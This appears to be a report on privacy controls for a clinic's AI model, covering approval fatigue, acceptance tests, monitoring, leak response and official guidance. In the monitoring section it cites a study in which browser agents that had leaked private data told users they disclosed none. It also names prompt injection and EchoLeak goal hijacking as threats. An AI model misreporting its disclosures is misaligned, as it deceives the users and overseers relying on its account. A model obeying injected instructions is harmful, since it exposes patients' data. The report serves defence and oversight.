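The clinic needs different web search settings for different tasks. The assistant can summarise notes or draft a letter without searching, so search stays off for those tasks. Missing a new drug safety warning could injure someone, so for drug questions the assistant checks the local copy first and may then send a general query without asking permission.

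A local index is probably the clinic's best investment because it keeps most drug questions from reaching the search provider. The clinic has to decide how old its copy of the drug reference can get before the mediator treats it as out of date.

A contract that forbids the recipient to keep data works better for the model's vendor than for the calendar company, which has to store appointments. It leaves less for a thief to steal, but the recipient still receives the data. The clinic should not mistake a product's "temporary" mode for such a contract. According to *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide that the digital rights group EFF last reviewed in August 2026, Google's Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and ChatGPT and Claude keep them for 30 days.

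The clinic could also send its searches through a relay, a service that forwards them so that the search provider sees the relay's network address instead of the clinic's. This makes general queries harder to connect with a small group of patients. However, the relay does not remove names from queries, and it is another recipient of the data. The clinic should choose a relay that cannot decrypt the queries and check that its search account does not identify the clinic to the provider.

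### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Asking a person to approve every external call may therefore be less safe than it looks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

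Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But a patient's surname in a search query looks much less alarming than a destructive command, so clinic staff might not do any better.

Developers also report paying limited attention to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only access. A web search is read-only in this sense, so a request to run one would probably receive little scrutiny even if the query contained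 private data.

#### Letting users set their own rules

Standing rules could reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated reviewer passed to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money or reading private information.

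| | Decide on every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| People whose private messages the assistant read | 35% | 43% | 54% |

The group with its own rules was the least protected, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups did. The groups were small, some participants joined the rules group without random assignment, and nobody's real messages were at stake. Still, the "never" rules all worked as intended and together blocked 31 unrequested actions. The clinic should set its own "never" rules for patient data instead of letting staff choose "ask".

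#### Approving a purpose instead of each call

The clinic could ask the doctor to approve a whole purpose, such as "find this consultant's address and send the referral". The mediator would then allow only the recipients and data needed for that purpose. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so this is weak evidence that they would notice a privacy problem.

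An approval for a purpose should expire when the task ends. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may only be approving out of fatigue.

The approval screen should name the recipient and show the exact personal data, since vague requests are a known problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the action would do.

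Even a clear screen may not be enough, because people do not always recognise a privacy leak. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), 48% of participants preferred an assistant's reply to their own or thought both were equally good, although the assistant's leaked more. If participants had sent the replies they chose, leakage would have risen from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how ties are counted.

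#### Do people read displayed queries?

No study seems to have measured whether people read the search queries that an assistant displays. The closest evidence is about the sources that assistants cite, which few people look at. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses a month of browsing data from 900 people in the US, who clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to Google's AI summaries.

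People may read queries more often than sources, because queries are shorter and need no click. But an assistant such as Copilot Chat shows its queries with the answer, after the search provider has already received them, so the clinic could not use the display as a check that prevents leaks. Microsoft suggests that users can learn from the queries to write better prompts, and the clinic could use them for that.

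### Acceptance tests

The clinic should test the assistant with invented patients and mock versions of the outside services before connecting it to real notes, and repeat the tests whenever the model, a tool or the mediator changes. The limits in the table are examples, since no security body appears to have set a standard.

| Measure | What the tester calculates | Clinic's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Needless calls | External calls that did not improve the answer, as a share of all external calls | 10% |
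| Missed calls | Requests that needed an external call but did not get one, as a share of all requests that needed one | 5% overall; none in a fixed set of drug safety questions |
| Calls with excess data | External calls containing personal data that the tool did not need, as a share of all external calls | 5% overall; no patient's name in a web search |
| Recovery by an adversary model | Private facts that a model guesses from the recipients' logs, compared with what it guesses without them | No clear increase |

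The first two measures need the with-and-without test, and the third needs a table of which facts each tool requires. The tester should check what the mock services received, because a call that the mediator cleaned or stopped did not leak. The tester should also record the model's original calls to see how much of the protection comes from the mediator.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) corrects for refusals by dividing the leakage rate by the share of tasks the assistant attempted. An assistant that leaks in 4% of all tasks but refuses half of them has a corrected rate of 8%.

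For the adversary test, the tester gives a language model the log of one recipient at a time and asks it to guess each invented patient's condition. The tester repeats the test with the combined logs of recipients that share a supplier, and again with no log. The run with no log is needed because a model can guess common conditions correctly by chance. With 100 invented patients, a rise from 9% to 12% could easily be chance, so the clinic needs several hundred. It should use at least two adversary models, since one may correctly guess conditions that another misses.

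#### How many calls to test

To estimate a rate p within a chosen margin at 95% confidence, the approximate number of calls is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

If the clinic expects 5% of calls to contain excess data and wants to know the rate to within 1.5 percentage points, it needs:

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.015² ≈ 811

If 5% of those 811 calls contain excess data, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 6.5%, so a 5% result does not show that the assistant meets a 5% limit. To be reasonably confident that it does, the clinic should accept no more than 28 calls with excess data out of 811, or about 3.5%.

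The formula holds only if the calls are independent, but calls from the same task often share a fault. If the tasks average five calls each and the correlation between calls in a task is 0.2, the clinic needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many calls, or about 1,460. The simplest way to avoid this increase is to take one random call from each of 811 tasks. Missed calls need a separate sample of requests, because the log contains only the calls the assistant made.

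A test of this size cannot rule out rare failures. If no web search among the 811 calls contains a patient's name, the true rate could still be about 0.37%. At 500 calls a day, that would be almost two leaks a day. The clinic should also try to provoke serious leaks in testing, for example with unusual names, misspellings, and pages containing planted instructions. It should also switch the mediator off during a test and confirm that the network blocks everything.

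### Monitoring the live assistant

The assistant's own account of what it disclosed is too unreliable for monitoring. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which browser agents had leaked private information. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. The clinic should rely on records from the mediator and the network instead.

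| Sign of trouble | Possible cause | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries become longer | The model is copying notes into them | Read a sample and shorten the field |
| Calls per request jump | The vendor changed the model | Repeat the acceptance tests |
| The network log shows a new destination | A new supplier, a background upload or prompt injection | Block it until someone identifies it |
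| The mediator blocks almost nothing | It may have stopped checking | Send a test query with an invented patient's name |
| Staff approve nearly every request within seconds | Approval fatigue | Remove unnecessary requests |
| An invented patient's name appears in outgoing traffic | Data is leaving by an unchecked route | Stop all external calls |

The last sign works only if the clinic has planted a few invented patients in its notes. Nobody has a legitimate reason to look them up, so their names should never appear in an external call.

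Automated checks miss queries that look normal, so someone should also read a random sample. At 63 calls a week, a reviewer would read 811 in about three months. The clinic should occasionally add a known bad call to the sample to check that the reviewer notices it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising an agent on programming tasks were often highly confident while missing faults that produced no visible error. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites earlier user studies in which a screen designed to help people find an agent's errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

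### After a leak

Suppose the mediator fails to recognise a misspelled surname, and the assistant searches for a patient's name together with "lithium". The clinic cannot recall the query, but it can limit further harm:

1. Switch the assistant to local answers only. If an attacker may be involved, replace the access keys for its tools.
2. Save the mediator's and the network's records before they expire.
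3. Find out which patients, facts and recipients the leak involved. Search for similar calls, since the same fault may have caused others.
4. Ask each recipient to delete its copy and confirm this in writing, but assume that a copy may survive.
5. Decide whom to tell. Under the GDPR, the clinic normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely. If the risk is high, it must also tell the patients.
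6. Add the leaked query to the acceptance tests, and repeat them before turning web search back on.

A patient cannot change a diagnosis the way they can change a leaked password, so the clinic should tell them exactly what it disclosed and to whom. The patient can then judge the risk and recognise a scam that uses the information.

### The call log as a store of sensitive data

The clinic needs a log to run its tests, investigate leaks and tell patients which outside recipients got their data. But the log gathers sensitive queries from many patients in one place, including queries the mediator blocked. If it records blocked calls in full, it may reveal more than any outside recipient received. EFF warns that data stored by AI companies is exposed to breaches and government requests, and the same is true of the clinic's log.

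Shortening the log entries does not solve this. In Mohammadi and colleagues' test, a model identified nearly as many sensitive topics from a log with truncated arguments as from the full calls. The clinic could instead keep the full text for 30 days in an encrypted store that only two people can open, then keep only the date, the recipient, the type of data and a code for the patient. It could store the key to the codes separately. For blocked calls, it could replace the private values with labels such as "patient's name" from the start.

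If the retention period is short, the clinic may learn of a leak only after the full text has been deleted. Website owners, for example, saw ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console for weeks before the cause became public. A clinic that expects to find leaks slowly may prefer to keep the text for 90 days, with stricter limits on who can read the log.

The assistant should not be able to read, change or delete the log. Otherwise a prompt injection could expose every patient's queries or remove evidence of the attack.

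### How the policy compares with official guidance

The fullest official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The clinic's policy follows much of its advice. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools, minimal access rights, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and systems that stop and ask a person when uncertain. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the AI, to decide when a person must approve an action.

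They do not tell organisations to measure or reduce needless calls. An assistant could follow their advice on access rights and still send a pointless search through an approved tool. They also give no rule for what a search query may contain. Their closest recommendation is data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive data leaving a system.

The agencies list outgoing network traffic as an example of an action that may need human approval because a mistake would have serious consequences. If the clinic required approval for every search, it would probably cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. Allowing general queries automatically and blocking patient data outright fits the evidence better.

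The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends logging tool calls and approvals, and preparing a response for cases where an agent "did something it shouldn't". It also recommends limiting the number of tool calls, though the aim is to prevent endless loops and unexpected bills.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes closest to a rule on needless calls. OWASP (2025) lists risks for AI agents, including the misuse of legitimate tools, and gives EchoLeak as an example of an attacker hijacking an agent's goal. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. A deployer could reasonably extend this principle to individual calls. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten categories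 in OWASP's separate 2026 list for language model applications in general. They include sensitive information disclosure and "unbounded consumption", but none is specifically about needless calls.

NIST, the US standards institute, has not yet published its planned security controls for AI agents. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, still lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed topics. The only draft controls on the page are an outline for predictive AI, so the clinic cannot use them to check its policy.

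The clinic departs from official advice in one important way, by letting the assistant read patients' notes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and this task is plainly sensitive. If the clinic followed the advice, it would disconnect the notes and use the assistant only for general questions and perhaps simple bookings. The doctor would then have to look up Nadia Rahman's medication and ask about the two drugs without naming her. That would take a little longer, but the assistant would have no patient record to leak.
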